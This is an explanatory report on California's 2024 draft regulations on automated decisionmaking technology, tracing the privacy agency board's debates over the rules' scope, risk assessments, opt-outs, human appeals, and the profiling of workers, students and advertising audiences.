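# California's 2024 draft rules on automated decisionmaking and the privacy board's debates over them

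## How the drafts were written and why the board split over moving them forward

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) lets Californians see and correct the personal information that businesses hold about them, ask businesses to delete it, and forbid its sale. In November 2020 the state's voters approved Proposition 24, which strengthened the act and created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to write and enforce rules under it. The agency's tasks included writing rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), which is roughly software that makes decisions about people or does much of the work of making them.

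That task took about four years. The agency's staff brought a revised draft to its five-member board in March 2024 and another in July. The members disagreed about how much software the rules should cover, about the profiling of workers and students, and about whether people should be able to keep their data out of AI training. They also disagreed about procedure, which they voted on first. The board had to decide whether to advance the March draft even though two members thought it risked exceeding the agency's legal powers.

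### The powers, the board and the four duties

Under the statute, the governor appoints the board's chair and one other member. The attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one member each. In March 2024 the chair was Jennifer Urban, a law professor. The other members were Vinhcent Le and Lydia de la Torre, both lawyers; Jeffrey Worthe, the newest member; and Alastair Mactaggart, who had founded Californians for Consumer Privacy, the group behind Proposition 24. California's open-meeting law, the Bagley-Keene Act, kept the members from working out a text together in private. Each could talk to staff between meetings, but staff could not tell one member what another had said. These limits slowed the work and put most of the argument on the public record.

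Much of the board's disagreement in 2024 was about how much authority the agency has under the two short paragraphs of the Civil Code that authorize the rules. The 2024 transcripts cite them as section 1798.185(a)(15) and (a)(16), though later amendments renumbered them. Paragraph (a)(15) concerns businesses whose processing of personal information presents a significant risk to consumers' privacy or security. It is the basis for the rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, and it does not mention ADMT. Paragraph (a)(16) directs the agency to write rules on access and opt-out rights for businesses' use of ADMT, including profiling, which is the automated evaluation or prediction of things about a person.

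The staff built four duties and rights from them, which two agency lawyers, Kristen Anderson and Neelofer Shaikh, explained to the board in a session recorded in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2024). Suppose a housing company wants to use software to score people who apply for its apartments. It must first write a risk assessment that weighs the dangers to applicants' privacy against the benefits. If the dangers are greater, it may not go ahead. It sends the agency a short form of the assessment. Before it scores an applicant, it gives her a pre-use notice that explains what the software is for, how it reaches its output and what part a human plays. She can then opt out, and the company may not run her information through the software. If she opts out later, the company has at most 15 business days to stop. If she goes ahead, she can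 use her access right afterwards to learn her score and what the company did with it.

One exception let the company in this example deny her the opt-out if it allowed her to appeal to a qualified human with power to overturn the decision, though it would still have to give her the notice and the access. The duties applied only to ADMT used for significant decisions in fields such as housing, employment and healthcare, for what the drafts called extensive profiling, or for some kinds of AI training.

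### From public comments to a staff draft

The board first asked the public for comments in September 2021, before it had an executive director, and received about 1,500 pages. Two days of online sessions followed in 2022, one of them on automated decisions, and then a narrower call for comments in spring 2023. Ashkan Soltani, the executive director, told the board in March 2024 that the agency had received two or three thousand pages, counting comments on an earlier set of rules. He estimated that about 90 percent of the comments had come from lobby and advocacy groups, with industry heavily represented.

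Staff wrote the first drafts, working with the New Rules Subcommittee, whose two members were Le and de la Torre. Le had joined the board in 2021 from the Greenlining Institute, an Oakland advocacy group, where he worked as a lawyer on bias in automated systems. He had also worked on bills with similar definitions and exceptions, and he told his colleagues that he had spent three years asking industry for better wording and rarely got any. De la Torre taught privacy law and knew the European rules well. She repeatedly pressed for California to align its tests with those of Europe and Colorado.

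Drafts on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments reached the board in September 2023, and one on ADMT followed in December. At the December meeting, the board advanced the cybersecurity draft to the next stage and sent the other two back to staff for revision. The subcommittee was still presenting the drafts then. In the transcript published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2023), general counsel Philip Laird says its members will take the board through the risk assessment draft. The revised texts appeared in February 2024, according to The National Law Review's *CPPA Board Holds Meeting on Revised Draft Regulations for Risk Assessment* (2024), and the agency's lawyers, rather than the subcommittee, presented them in March.

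When Urban remarked on March 8 that Le and de la Torre had worked on the text with staff for two years, de la Torre replied that the subcommittee had not approved it. It was a staff draft, she said, and "this is not a subcommittee draft." Le was "a little unhappy" with some changes, which he attributed to compromise, but he wanted the draft to move forward. The two people who had worked longest on the rules no longer agreed about them, so the board had no joint recommendation to rely on.

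### March 8, 2024: more time or more readers

Laird opened the discussion by explaining that a yes vote would only let staff prepare the papers needed to start formal rulemaking, chiefly a statement of reasons for every provision and an economic analysis for the state's Department of Finance to review. Meanwhile, staff would tour the state to explain the drafts. The package would then return to the board, probably in July, for a second vote on whether to publish it. Publishing the notice would start the statutory rulemaking process, which opens with a 45-day comment period and must normally end within a year.

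De la Torre thought it wasteful to have staff write hundreds of pages in support of the current text if the board expected to change it. Her worry had some basis, since Soltani said that a change large enough to alter the economic analysis would take perhaps four months, and that the Department of Finance would then have 60 days to review the new version. Laird answered that California's process is designed for texts to change after publication and provides for the extra paperwork.

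Mactaggart objected to the text itself. He thought the definition of ADMT would cover nearly all software that helps a person decide anything important. He had said so in December, and he considered the March version materially the same. He wanted the text narrowed before anyone outside saw it, and he thought the board could already do that using the statute and the laws of other jurisdictions.

De la Torre based her case for delay on his. She proposed waiting two months and forming a new subcommittee with Mactaggart and perhaps Worthe, who she thought could get a response from the governor's office. She was about to leave the board. She wanted a text that all five members could support, because she expected a lawsuit. The California Chamber of Commerce had already brought a case against the board, which had met in closed session about it earlier that day. Mactaggart, she said, "literally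 wrote the law," and she did not see how the agency could defend a reading of its powers that he had voted against. She added that his organization might well be drawn into the lawsuit. Just before the vote, she warned that the agency could lose its delegated authority as well as the rules. She argued that it would do better to succeed with modest rules and then ask the legislature for wider powers.

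This argument is legally weaker than it sounds. California courts interpret a ballot measure as voters would have understood it, and they give little weight to its drafter's later statements. The margin of a vote doesn't change an agency's authority either. De la Torre's point about appearances was more convincing, since opponents would certainly quote Mactaggart, but Mactaggart was uncomfortable with the role and said, "I don't think I'm that special."

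Le replied that all votes were equal, and that if the board narrowed the scope to win Mactaggart's vote, it might lose Le's. This seems to me the decisive problem with the plan for unanimity.

 

Two months or a new subcommittee would not have resolved the disagreement, because the two men wanted to change the text in opposite ways. Worthe did not think the vote had to be unanimous at this stage. He said that someone would sue whatever the rules contained, and that the board should aim for a 5-0 vote on adoption.

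De la Torre also wanted the governor's office to give its opinion of the text before the board voted, because a letter to the agency had claimed that the drafts conflicted with Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order on AI. Laird saw no inconsistency. Le, who had worked with the governor's office on carrying out the order, said it dealt mostly with how state agencies use generative AI, while the drafts dealt with private businesses. De la Torre conceded that she had not read the order, but she thought it showed where the executive branch wanted to go. Staff had briefed the governor's office on the new version and received no comments. Laird promised to try again but said he could not make the office answer.

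Urban suggested that Mactaggart take his concerns to staff between meetings. De la Torre distrusted that approach. For more than two years she had asked staff to change a provision on the purposes for which a business may reuse data, and she had understood that they lacked the resources to do it. That morning she had learned that the agency's lawyers thought she was wrong on the law. She did not want another member to have the same experience.

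Le answered these objections with an argument about tactics. He said it is easier to narrow a draft that is too broad than to widen one that is too narrow, because cuts lower the estimated costs and additions raise them. He also expected industry to comment more than anyone else, so a broad text would draw plenty of advice on how to narrow it, while few groups had the resources to argue for expanding a narrow one.

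Soltani's account of the earlier comments lends this some support. But of the sixteen people who spoke on the drafts at the meeting that afternoon, five represented business groups, and most of the rest came from unions, consumer and privacy organizations, worker advocates and the arts. Several of them complained that staff had already narrowed the text too far. Le mostly had written comments in mind, though, and a long written submission takes much more work than speaking for three minutes on Zoom.

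Worthe and Urban reached Le's conclusion with a simpler argument. Worthe had heard the same debate in December and again in March, with experts on both sides. He said staff could not satisfy two opposite readings of one sentence, and he would rather hear a third opinion, "or a 30th." He would accept a two-month delay later if it saved another year of debate among the same five people. Urban said that "extra time is not as valuable as extra information." Mactaggart and de la Torre did not dispute that outside views were useful, but they doubted that the board would learn anything new, since law firms and business groups had been telling it for years that the drafts went too far.

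Urban divided the motion at Mactaggart's suggestion. The board voted 5-0 to advance the updates to existing rules. Le, Worthe and Urban voted to advance the ADMT and risk assessment drafts, and de la Torre and Mactaggart voted against. The 3-2 vote authorized staff to prepare the rulemaking papers and to make changes for clarity or legal compliance. It also included one addition from Le, which all five had agreed on, that the short form of a risk assessment should list the safeguards a business has put in place. The vote did not open the comment period, and the board could still rewrite the drafts or drop them.

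### July 16, 2024: a larger package and no vote

De la Torre had left the board by the next meeting, on May 10. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2024) for that date lists Drew Liebert among the members but not her. Worthe was absent on July 16, so four members took up the drafts: Le, Liebert, Mactaggart and Urban. By then, staff had put everything in one package, which covered ADMT, risk assessments, cybersecurity audits, insurance companies and updates to existing rules.

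Accounts differ on when the agency posted the package. Perkins Coie's *CPPA Regulatory Delays and Enforcement Updates* (2024) puts the release four days before the meeting, which gives July 12, while Sircar (2024), in *The California Regulator Publishes New CCPA Regulations for Public Comment*, gives July 15. The first date was a Friday and the second a Monday, so the most likely explanation is that some readers found the package only after the weekend. Either way, the public had at most four days to read several hundred pages before the meeting.

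The economic assessment was not ready. California requires a detailed one, called a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment, for rules with large economic effects, and the Department of Finance had to approve it before the agency could publish its proposal. The meeting papers listed on the California Privacy Protection Agency's *July 16, 2024 Board Meeting* (2024) page included only preliminary estimates. The assessment that later accompanied the formal proposal put the direct cost to businesses at about $3.5 billion in the first year. Le's tactic of starting with a broad draft had a drawback that he had not mentioned in March, which is that economists must estimate the cost of that draft, giving its opponents a large number to quote.

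The longest exchange on risk assessments concerned a choice left alone in March. Under the draft, a business that made a significant decision about someone had to do a risk assessment on that ground only if it used ADMT, and Mactaggart could not see why. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2024) for July 16, he imagines ten people in a room who deny someone housing on the basis of personal information. He argued that the denial matters just as much to the person, and that paragraph (a)(15) is about risky processing, whatever the technology. Staff had applied an ADMT "gate" to significant decisions but not to the sale of personal information or the processing of sensitive data.

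Shaikh defended the gate by arguing that software can make consequential decisions about many people within seconds, and that the people affected often cannot see how it works. Anderson added that the statute specifically requires the agency to regulate ADMT, though she acknowledged that this requirement is in a different provision. Urban gave the example of an algorithm that misjudged how much home care people needed. Some could not get to the bathroom, and the harm was discovered only when someone managed to reach another person and report it.

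These are good reasons to think that automation adds risk, but they do not show that a human decision made with the same data carries too little risk to assess. Le at first believed that the draft already covered such decisions, but he later called Mactaggart's point well taken. He explained that limiting assessments to automated decisions had been a way to reduce the burden on businesses. Removing that limit might bring in more businesses and require more economic analysis.

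This was an odd reversal, since in March Mactaggart had complained that nearly every business would have to do a risk assessment. He answered that the rules should cover denials of things like housing, loans and jobs, not the vaguer "access" to them, and that the number of businesses affected might then even fall. Nobody at the meeting had figures to test this. Le thought it "a perfect topic for comments for the public." Privacy World's *California Privacy Regs Advance But Vote on Drafts Delayed* (2024) reports that the board asked staff to set out the alternatives when they called for comments, especially the choice between covering all processing that leads to consequential decisions and covering only processing that uses ADMT.

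The board then did not advance the drafts. Alston & Bird (2024) wrote that it "voted against advancing the regulations," partly because members disagreed about scope, but Privacy World states that it did not vote on the drafts at all. Privacy World's account fits better with Laird's statement at the meeting, reported in Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CPPA Board Discusses Upcoming Formal Rulemaking on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2024), that the agency was still in a "pre-step" before formal rulemaking. The board could not have opened the comment period that day, even by a unanimous vote, because the economic assessment had not been approved.

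On November 8, 2024, the board voted 4-1 to move the drafts forward, with Mactaggart against, as Mondaq's *Fasten Your Seatbelts* reports. After cutting back the text, the board adopted the rules 5-0 on July 24, 2025. By then, Brandie Nonnecke had joined the board and Le had left. The state's Office of Administrative Law, which checks that agencies have legal authority for their rules, approved them in September 2025. They took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to meet the ADMT requirements.

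## Which software and which decisions the rules would cover

Mactaggart voted against the drafts in March and November 2024, largely because he thought their definition of automated decisionmaking technology covered nearly all the software that businesses use. Le worried that the same definition would let companies avoid the rules. The text partly supported both readings, and the board did not resolve the question until it rewrote the definition in 2025.

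### The two steps

The earliest and widest of these definitions appeared in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023), which the board saw that December. It covered any system, software or process that handled personal information and used computation, even as just one part of the system, to make or execute a decision or to "facilitate human decisionmaking." Almost any office software facilitates decisions, if only by displaying figures that people look at before making them.

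Staff narrowed the definition of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) in March. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024) defined ADMT as technology that processed personal information and used computation to "execute a decision," "replace human decisionmaking" or "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking." Software that rejects rental applications by itself replaces human decisionmaking. Software "substantially facilitates" it when a human still decides but uses the software's output as "a key factor." The draft's example was a score that a reviewer uses as "a primary factor" in a significant decision about someone.

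"Key" is a slightly looser word than "primary," since a decision can have four or five key factors but could hardly have that many primary ones. Shaikh, one of the agency's lawyers, told the board that the technology should have played "a very meaningful role," which was a third version. Much of the later argument came from this uncertainty.

The draft imposed duties on a business's use of ADMT only when the business used it in one of the listed ways, the most important of which was for a significant decision. The draft defined this as a decision that results in "access to, or the provision or denial of," housing, insurance, lending and other financial services, healthcare, education, employment and contract work (including pay), criminal justice, or essential goods and services such as groceries or fuel. The December draft listed the same fields but used a longer term, "decision that produces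 legal or similarly significant effects." In March, staff added examples and excluded decisions made with information that the CCPA exempts, which includes some medical, financial and credit data.

A business therefore had to check both whether its software counted as ADMT and whether the rules covered how it was used. A program that picks a listener's next song may well be ADMT, but picking songs is not on the list of covered uses. A landlord who rejects a tenant after reading a handwritten letter has made a significant decision without using ADMT.

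### Spreadsheets, grades and a credit report

Many commenters had told the agency they did not want rules for calculators and spellcheckers. The March draft therefore excluded calculators, spellcheckers, databases, spreadsheets, firewalls, spam filters and the services that keep websites running from ADMT, but only if they did not execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking or substantially facilitate it. Tools that do none of those things already fell outside the definition, so the list did not narrow it. Shaikh called the list a meaningful exception, and it may have reassured some businesses, but it did not address Mactaggart's objection.

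The draft also barred businesses from using the listed tools to get around the rules. In its example, an employer that used spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to dismiss would be using ADMT.

De la Torre found this example confusing. She graded her students with a spreadsheet that weighted one mark at 70 percent and participation at 30 percent, and she asked whether that formula made it ADMT. Urban thought not, because de la Torre's own standard drove the decision and the spreadsheet only did the math. De la Torre replied that the result "literally drives my decision" between an A and a B. Le explained that the clause was aimed at companies that build an entire machine-learning system inside Excel to avoid buying one that the rules would cover. De la Torre suggested that the text should then refer to complex formulas.

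Complexity would have been a poor test, because an employer could dismiss everyone whose sales fell below a fixed number, using a simpler formula than de la Torre's. Urban's answer has a similar weakness, since that employer would also have chosen the standard and used a spreadsheet for the arithmetic. The second step separates the two cases better, because the draft listed dismissal among employment decisions, while its education list named admission, suspension, expulsion and credentials such as degrees, but not the grade in a single course. The education list was not exhaustive, though, so de la Torre had reason to ask for clearer wording.

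Mactaggart gave the example of a loan officer who reads a credit report. The report is a key factor in the decision, he said, and "all of a sudden that's ADM." Shaikh answered that the CCPA exempts information covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit reports, and that staff had therefore written the exemption into the definition of a significant decision.

Her answer resolves the credit report example because of where the data comes from, but it doesn't address the objection, since it leaves open whether a person who reads a computed score and then thinks about it should count as using ADMT. In one of the draft's examples, a hiring manager uses a score of an applicant's compatibility as a key factor. No credit law exempts that score, so the manager would be using ADMT even after spending an afternoon on the application.

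### Would nearly every business owe a risk assessment?

The California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript of the March 8 meeting has the fullest version of Mactaggart's argument about risk assessments. He made it in pieces, which fit together like this:

1. Paragraph (a)(15) of the statute is aimed at businesses whose processing of personal information presents a significant risk to consumers' privacy or security.
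2. People now get output from software and then make decisions. If the output is a key factor, the software is ADMT, no matter how much thought the human adds.
3. The listed fields, taken together, are "the economy."
4. Nearly every business that the CCPA covers would therefore owe a risk assessment, including businesses that do nothing dangerous with personal information.

Shaikh disputed the second step. She said a business would not be using ADMT just because someone consulted software along the way, and that staff had tried to find a middle ground between people who thought the definition too broad and those who thought it too narrow. Urban objected to the third step, saying the draft covered only significant decisions. Le added that the CCPA applies only to businesses with more than $25 million in revenue, though de la Torre pointed out that a smaller business can also qualify if it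 holds enough records.

Even so, Mactaggart was probably right about the numbers. Hiring and pay were on the list of covered decisions, and it would be unusual for a company of that size to use no scoring or ranking software for either.

The draft covered decisions that result in "access to" a service, and Mactaggart asked whether that meant seeing an ad or having a bank on the corner. Le agreed that the phrase might be too broad, and Shaikh said that staff could fix it before or during formal rulemaking.

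Le agreed that the fields amounted to the economy, but said these were the places where people trying to move up had felt shut out and where Californians should have stronger rights. He also disputed Mactaggart's idea of privacy, arguing that a company harms a person's privacy when it uses their data to make an inaccurate or biased decision about them. Mactaggart thought this took the board far from its subject. Nobody was against a more equitable society, he said, but the statute was about privacy, and it already let people see their information and correct it. He asked how a small business that bought ordinary software off the shelf was hurting anyone's privacy, and suggested that automated decisions might even protect it better.

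Urban called both positions reasonable. In her view, personal information does no harm until someone uses it, so how a business uses it has to matter.

Le's view fits the statute better than Mactaggart acknowledged. The right to correct information, which Mactaggart himself cited, makes sense only if wrong information can hurt people even when nobody leaks it. Le's argument is weaker when the data are accurate but the model treats a group unfairly. That is a serious harm, but discrimination law addresses it more directly than privacy law does.

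Urban also replied that Mactaggart kept looking at one definition when "you have to look at the entire system together." The CCPA's size thresholds, the definition of ADMT, the list of decisions and the exceptions each narrowed what the rules covered. This is a good answer to a complaint about opt-outs but a weaker one for risk assessments, because the exceptions to the opt-out did not excuse a business from writing a risk assessment. Mactaggart wanted rules tailored to the problem instead of a draft that, he thought, covered everything and then added "a large bunch of exceptions."

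### A human before the decision, or after it

The most important exception here let a business offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out for any significant decision. The business had to choose a reviewer qualified to understand the decision and its consequences, and the reviewer had to consider the relevant information the person sent in. Appealing had to be easy and take few steps.

Le would have preferred a plain opt-out. He expected most companies to offer appeals instead, though, and he thought that was worth encouraging. (The transcript credits some of these remarks to Mactaggart, but they are replies to Mactaggart's own argument.)

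Mactaggart said that the draft did "the exact opposite" of Colorado's privacy law, under which a consumer cannot opt out if a human reviews the software's output and uses it as one input. Le thought the two approaches were very close, since in both of them a human's involvement removes the opt-out. Mactaggart also cited Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. The three rules compare as follows for a decision with serious effects, such as refusing someone an apartment:

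| | Software decides alone | A human weighs the output and decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Right to refuse, with exceptions | Not covered |
| Colorado | Opt-out | No opt-out |
| California, March 2024 draft | Opt-out, unless the business offers an appeal | The same, if the output is a key factor |

The draft was stricter than Colorado's rule in some cases and more lenient in others. In Colorado the human has to take part in the decision, while the draft's exception required a human afterwards, to hear appeals. The draft was stricter with a landlord who studied an applicant's score carefully before deciding, who would have had to offer either an opt-out or an appeal. It was more lenient with a landlord who let software reject applicants with no human involved, who could have continued as long as a qualified person heard appeals. Neither Le nor Mactaggart mentioned this leniency,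 though it ought to have bothered Le. The careful hiring manager might have had to offer neither an opt-out nor an appeal, because the draft had a separate exception, with some further conditions, for hiring software that the business had tested for accuracy and discrimination.

Mactaggart preferred Colorado's rule partly because it was simpler, and said a Colorado business with people involved in its decisions is "not even covered." Le replied that such a business is covered because it must still give the consumer information, even though it may refuse the opt-out.

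On risk assessments, Shaikh supported Le by reading out Colorado's rule 9.06. It requires an assessment of profiling that presents a reasonably foreseeable risk of certain harms, including unfair or deceptive treatment, financial or physical injury, and offensive intrusion into someone's private affairs. By her reading, it applies whether the processing is solely automated, human reviewed or human involved. De la Torre objected that the Colorado statute itself contains a limiting list. It does, but the rule repeats that list, so it is essentially the one Shaikh had just read. Colorado therefore limits assessments by the kind of risk, not the amount of human involvement. The California draft had no such limit and treated every use of ADMT for a significant decision as risky enough to require an assessment.

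Mactaggart also said that the wording of paragraph (a)(16), which authorizes the rules on opt-outs and access, came from Article 22 and a related recital of the GDPR, both of which are about solely automated decisions. Shaikh noted that the paragraph refers to ADMT "including profiling" and has no such limit. The text supports her, since the word "solely" does not appear in what the voters approved. Mactaggart conceded that limiting the rules to solely automated decisions would encourage businesses to add a token human, and he thought Colorado's approach was better.

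### Le's loophole and de la Torre's wallpaper

Le made the opposite complaint on March 8. He said a company could simply claim that its software "didn't substantially facilitate" a decision, and he wanted more examples or a rule of thumb. He suggested that if about four fifths of the decisions agreed with the software's output, that could signal the software was substantially facilitating them.

Agreement between a manager and a program doesn't prove that the manager relied on the program. If 90 of 100 applicants are plainly unqualified, a competent manager and an accurate program will agree about most of them even if the manager never sees the program's output. The rate of agreement might still give the agency a reason to look more closely.

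Brynne O'Neal of the California Nurses Association told the board that hospitals and software developers often say their algorithms are only advisory, but nurses risk discipline if they do not follow the recommendations. Time pressure and fear of liability also push nurses to follow them. O'Neal added that if an employer decided its system fell outside the definition, the people affected would have no way to challenge that decision.

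De la Torre was concerned that the pre-use notices would "become wallpaper" if the rules had such a broad scope. She compared them to the warning labels about harmful substances that are everywhere in California and that she no longer reads.

The discussion moved on before anyone answered her, and the draft only partly addressed her point. It let a business combine several notices in one, so an employer could explain in a single document that it used the same program to monitor productivity and to assign work. That would reduce the notices from each company but not the number of companies sending them. Nor did the exceptions remove the requirement, since a business that offered appeals instead of opt-outs still had to give the notice, and often a second one if the decision went against the person. A narrow rule, which Mactaggart preferred to a broad one with exceptions, has a practical advantage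 here because a business outside the definition doesn't have to send any notice.

### From "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace"

In May 2024, staff held public sessions on the March text in Los Angeles, Fresno and Sacramento, and nearly 400 people attended. Shaikh summarized the comments at a July 16 meeting, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript. Some industry groups objected to the definition of ADMT. Several advocacy organizations called it too narrow and wanted the December version back. But one advocacy organization wanted fewer decisions to count as significant and no opt-out where software merely assisted. Another group thought appeals would burden consumers more than opting out would.

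The board argued about scope again that day, mostly over whether decisions made without ADMT should also require risk assessments. McDermott's *Draft CCPA Regulations Stalled as Agency Struggles With Applicability of ADMT Rules* (2024) attributes the lack of a vote to reservations about concepts such as the definition, although Urban said it was because she wanted to see the full economic assessment first. The definition hardly changed, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), dated November 22, still opens it with the March wording.

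Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Advances Regulations, Might Loosen Rules on Automated Decisions* reports that Mactaggart sharpened his objection at the November meeting by contrasting spreadsheets, which the draft excluded, with regression analysis, a long-established statistical method for estimating one quantity from others. He said a business would now have to do a risk assessment for using regression. That overstates the draft, under which either tool could be ADMT, depending on what a business did with it. But Le had moved some way toward Mactaggart's position and said he did not want risk assessments "for a Booking.com reservation." Laird, the general counsel, said the rules would not cover some of the examples he had heard that day, but he did not say which.

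In 2025 the board dropped the March definition. According to the National Law Review, the revised definition covers technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisionmaking, but not technology that merely executes a decision or substantially facilitates one. Under the adopted text, a business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

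The board also dropped insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services from the list of decisions, keeping finance and lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. It removed the phrase "access to" as well, so the rules now cover only the provision or denial of these things.

A hiring manager who studies a score and can ignore it is no longer using automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). An employer that uses a spreadsheet formula to decide whom to dismiss still is, unless someone with authority examines each result. Approving a list without reading it does not meet the test for human involvement, which makes the test stronger than a rule about "solely" automated decisions would be.

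Mactaggart thus got a threshold close to the one Colorado uses for opt-outs, but California also applies it to notices, access and risk assessments. If Shaikh read rule 9.06 correctly, Colorado can require an assessment of risky profiling even when a human is fully involved, while California's ADMT rules no longer require one for the same use. In March, Le and de la Torre had agreed that Californians should not have lesser rights than people in Colorado.

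The new wording addresses the main complaint of business groups. In March, a speaker for the California Asian Chamber of Commerce had told the board that the definition could cover even simple algorithms. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, had considered the November draft strong protection even though the board had already narrowed it, and had warned in a headline of the loosening that followed. The 2025 text also makes O'Neal's objection harder to answer. A hospital can say that its nurses understand the software's advice, weigh it and are free to reject it. If that is untrue in practice, patients will receive no pre-use notice and may never learn that there was anything to challenge.

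## Extensive profiling, and the rules for work and education

The March 2024 draft also covered businesses that never made a significant decision about anyone. A supermarket, for example, can learn a lot about shoppers by tracking their phones through its aisles. Staff put practices like this under a new heading, "extensive profiling," and applied the same duties to them as to software used to make decisions about loans or jobs.

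The California Privacy Protection Agency's March draft divided extensive profiling into three parts:

- **Work or educational profiling** is profiling job applicants, employees, contractors, students or applicants to educational programs through systematic observation.
- **Public profiling** is profiling people through systematic observation of a place open to the public, such as a shop, hospital, street or park.
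- **Profiling for behavioral advertising** has no observation requirement.

Earlier drafts had covered much of this without calling it extensive profiling. Byte Back's *CPPA Publishes Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology AI Regulations* (2023) noted that the November 2023 version already applied to some employee data, such as keystroke logger records. *CPPA's draft automated decision-making rules unpacked*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described advertising as only an option for the board to discuss in that version. Shaikh said in March that staff had understood the board to support including advertising, and she apologized if they had misheard.

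The observation requirement, new in March, narrowed the first two parts. The draft defined systematic observation as "methodical and regular or continuous observation," for example with Wi-Fi tracking, drones, video recording or license-plate readers. A recruiter who runs one résumé through a scoring program profiles the applicant but doesn't observe her systematically, so the program would fall under the rules on hiring decisions instead. A guard who watches camera screens all day observes people systematically, but no profiling occurs unless software evaluates them or predicts something about them.

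Such a requirement would have excluded much of the advertising that staff wanted to cover, because people often supply the data themselves. In one of the draft's examples, users of a budgeting app enter their income, and the business then shows them payday loan ads on other websites based on its evaluation of their interests and reliability.

### A wider definition of profiling

The CCPA already defined profiling. *California Issues Discussion Draft of Regulations on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2023) quotes the definition, which covers automated processing that evaluates things like someone's "performance at work, economic situation, health, personal preferences, interests." Staff added intelligence, ability, aptitude, mental health and predispositions.

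Anderson explained the added terms at the March 8 meeting, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript. Employers and schools most often want to predict applicants' intelligence, ability and aptitude. The statute mentioned performance at work but had no equivalent for schools that want to know how intelligent a child is. Health already included mental health, which staff named only to avoid doubt. Predispositions covered a person's tendencies and susceptibilities, which matter to advertisers as well as employers.

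Mactaggart complained that the resulting definition was broader than Europe's or Colorado's. He was right about the wording, but the statute expressly lets the agency define profiling further, and the statute's definition of personal information already includes profiles of people's predispositions, intelligence, abilities and aptitudes. The additions therefore had a stronger legal basis than some of the uses staff applied them to.

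### Ads on a company's own site

Behavioral advertising meant targeting ads at a person based on their activity, whether on other companies' sites or the business's own. It would include a shoe shop showing a returning customer boots because she looked at boots the week before.

The draft excluded contextual advertising, which depends on what the reader is looking at now, as long as the business did not use the reader's information to build a profile or change what the reader saw later, and did not pass it to someone else. Anderson said that search ads would probably be excluded too, depending on the facts. Mactaggart had favored contextual ads that same morning, when the board was discussing its own publicity campaign. He wanted the agency to place its ads beside articles about privacy rather than follow people who had shown an interest in the subject.

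The CCPA already let people stop businesses from sharing their data for advertising across different companies' sites, so the draft's main addition was the opt-out from ads based on a company's own data. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports praised the board for it. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce said that voters had approved limits only on cross-site advertising, and that the draft would require opt-outs where AI made no decision. Robbie Abelon, speaking for the California Asian Chamber of Commerce, expected customers to get worse, less personalized service.

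Daylami had a reasonable argument from the statute, which carefully defines cross-site advertising and gives people a specific right against it. It would be odd for voters to have limited that right to cross-site advertising and then let the agency remove the limit. But the paragraph on ADMT also directs the agency to write opt-out rules for "profiling," and guessing what someone wants to buy means evaluating their preferences and interests. That paragraph applies whether or not the company got the data from its own site.

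The draft was stricter about advertising than about hiring in one respect. Businesses had to let people opt out of behavioral advertising "in all circumstances," with no exception for testing, appeals or security.

### When an employer or school could refuse an opt-out

Whether someone could opt out depended on which significant decision or kind of profiling the software was for (pay here includes bonuses and benefits):

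| Use of the software | Security, fraud or safety exception | Human appeal exception | Evaluation exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring or admission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assigning work or setting pay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Credentials, suspension or expulsion of students | Yes | Yes | No |
| Work or educational profiling | Yes | No | Yes |
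| Public profiling | Yes | No | No |
| Behavioral advertising | No | No | No |

The evaluation exception was new in March. To use it, a business had to meet these conditions:

1. It used the software for hiring, admission, assigning work, setting pay, or profiling workers or students.
2. The software was necessary for that purpose, and the business used it for nothing else.
3. The business had evaluated the software to ensure that it worked as intended and did not discriminate against protected classes. If it had bought the software, it could review the seller's evaluation instead.
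4. It had put policies, procedures and training in place to keep the software accurate and free of discrimination.

Anderson defended the exception on grounds of scale. An employer might use software to screen thousands of résumés for a job that starts the same day, or to assign work almost instantly to hundreds of people based on their performance. The employer might not have time to set up a separate manual process for everyone who opts out.

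The exception was much wider than these examples suggest. It had no condition about the speed or number of decisions, so a university that takes four months over admissions could rely on it, as could a company that sets salaries once a year. The word "necessary" might have excluded some uses, since a firm with twelve applicants can read their applications itself. But the draft did not say how to judge necessity, and a business would make the first judgment itself.

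The exception covered profiling only if the software assessed a worker's performance or ability to perform, and the draft's definition of "performance at work" limited what an employer could monitor. The definition excluded union membership or interest in a union, looking for another job, and a worker's location off duty or on breaks. It also excluded personal email and social media accounts, except where the employer was only blocking or limiting their use on its systems or protecting confidential information. Students had similar protection for their personal accounts and for their location when they were not doing coursework.

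### A warehouse that sets shifts by score

Suppose a warehouse gives its workers badges that record their location all day. Software uses the records to score each worker's speed, then gives the best shifts to the people with the highest scores.

The tracking and scoring would be work profiling, because the observation is continuous and the score evaluates performance. Assigning the shifts would be a significant decision. The warehouse would therefore need a risk assessment for both uses. (It would not need one just to process sensitive data for payroll or health insurance, which the draft exempted.)

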